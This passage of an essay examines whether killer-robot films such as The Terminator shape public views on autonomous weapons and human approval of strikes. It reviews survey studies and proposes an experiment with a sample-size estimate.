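Some critics accuse the campaign of scaremongering. Others share its concerns about the weapons but think films direct attention to the wrong machines. Bode and colleagues cite researchers who argue that stories about superintelligent machines distract from more mundane uses of AI and hide the people and companies who make the decisions. Reynolds likewise draws attention to software that processes data and supports military decisions, such as the product that the American company Palantir says informs targeting in Ukraine.

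Lavender is a good example for these critics because analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of its targets. A person approved every attack, and Lavender did not rebel or fire a weapon. Someone whose idea of a dangerous military AI came from *The Terminator* might stop worrying after learning that a human was in the loop.

Fiction can also give people a false idea of the rules. One French respondent told Bode and colleagues that Isaac Asimov's three laws already regulate robots, and that it was distressing that "the military lobby is prepared to violate these laws". Asimov's laws have never bound any army. This is only one person, who may have been speaking loosely, but the remark is clearer evidence of fiction misleading somebody than the surveys' percentages are.

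In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter replies that the critics have a narrow view of science fiction. Duck of Minerva published her list of five more benign killer robots, which she says nobody seems to think about when worrying about autonomous weapons. Even the *Terminator* series has a benign killer robot. In the second film, a boy orders a reprogrammed Terminator not to kill anyone, and it later fires a huge machine gun at a line of police cars without killing any officers. A robot that shoots this accurately and obeys a child is more like an advertisement for armed robots than a warning. *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, published in The Conversation, also defends the *Terminator* films as helpful to the real debate.

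The campaigners can add that their demand for meaningful control is already about the quality of that control, as is the *RoboCop* film they praised. Their evidence that the label doesn't frighten people is a good answer to the charge of scaremongering but a weaker one to the charge of distraction, because a name that makes people no more afraid could still leave them worrying about the wrong thing.

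None of these studies measured whether thinking about *The Terminator* makes people less curious about how carefully an operator checks a target. The written answers that Bode and colleagues collected count somewhat against the idea, because people often worried about faulty technology or about people who would misuse AI, especially in the United States. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may be less influential than many assume. But many people in the four countries also seemed to know little about how armies already use AI, so there may be less for films to distract them from than the critics suppose.

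### The stories nobody has tested

None of these studies tests stories in which a robot waits for permission to fire. Young and Carpenter asked about films with killer robots in general, and Bode and colleagues did not include such stories as one of their four types. They did ask whether people had seen *RoboCop* and *I, Robot*, along with 13 other titles, but their published analysis doesn't compare people who had seen these films with people who hadn't. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because someone who ticks *The Terminator* may be thinking of either the robot that hunts people or the one that obeys a boy.

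Jungherr and colleagues found that people in all nine countries they studied were more willing to accept lethal AI with a human in the loop than lethal AI acting alone, but they did not ask about fiction. People could reach this view from ordinary ideas about responsibility, without having read any science fiction, so the finding does not show that decades of fictional robots that ask first influenced them. DoDAAM's customers, for example, wanted a lock on its sentry gun simply to prevent mistakes.

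There is no good evidence that these stories have led the public to trust human approval, or to be more suspicious of approval given in a hurry. The results for killer robots don't settle the question, because a film about a machine that escapes control raises different worries from one about a machine that obeys a careless sergeant.

An experiment could test this directly. Calvert Jones and Celia Paris ran three experiments on dystopian fiction for *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018). Dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Contrary to conventional wisdom, the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics. Jones and Paris recommend studying one genre at a time, since different kinds of fiction may have different effects.

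For armed robots, researchers could give one group a story in which the sergeant looks closely and sees that the man is carrying a pipe. Another group would read the same story, except that she approves the shot without looking. A third would read about a robot that rebels, and a fourth about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone would say whether a robot should need permission to fire, and how much time and information the person giving it should have. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups, on a question that divides people about equally, each group would need roughly

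16 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,600 people,

or 6,400 in all, more than six times as many as Young and Carpenter had.

The two stories about the sergeant would need separate groups even though the robot waits for permission in both. If the careful sergeant raised people's trust in human approval by five points and the careless one lowered it by five, a study that combined them would show no effect.
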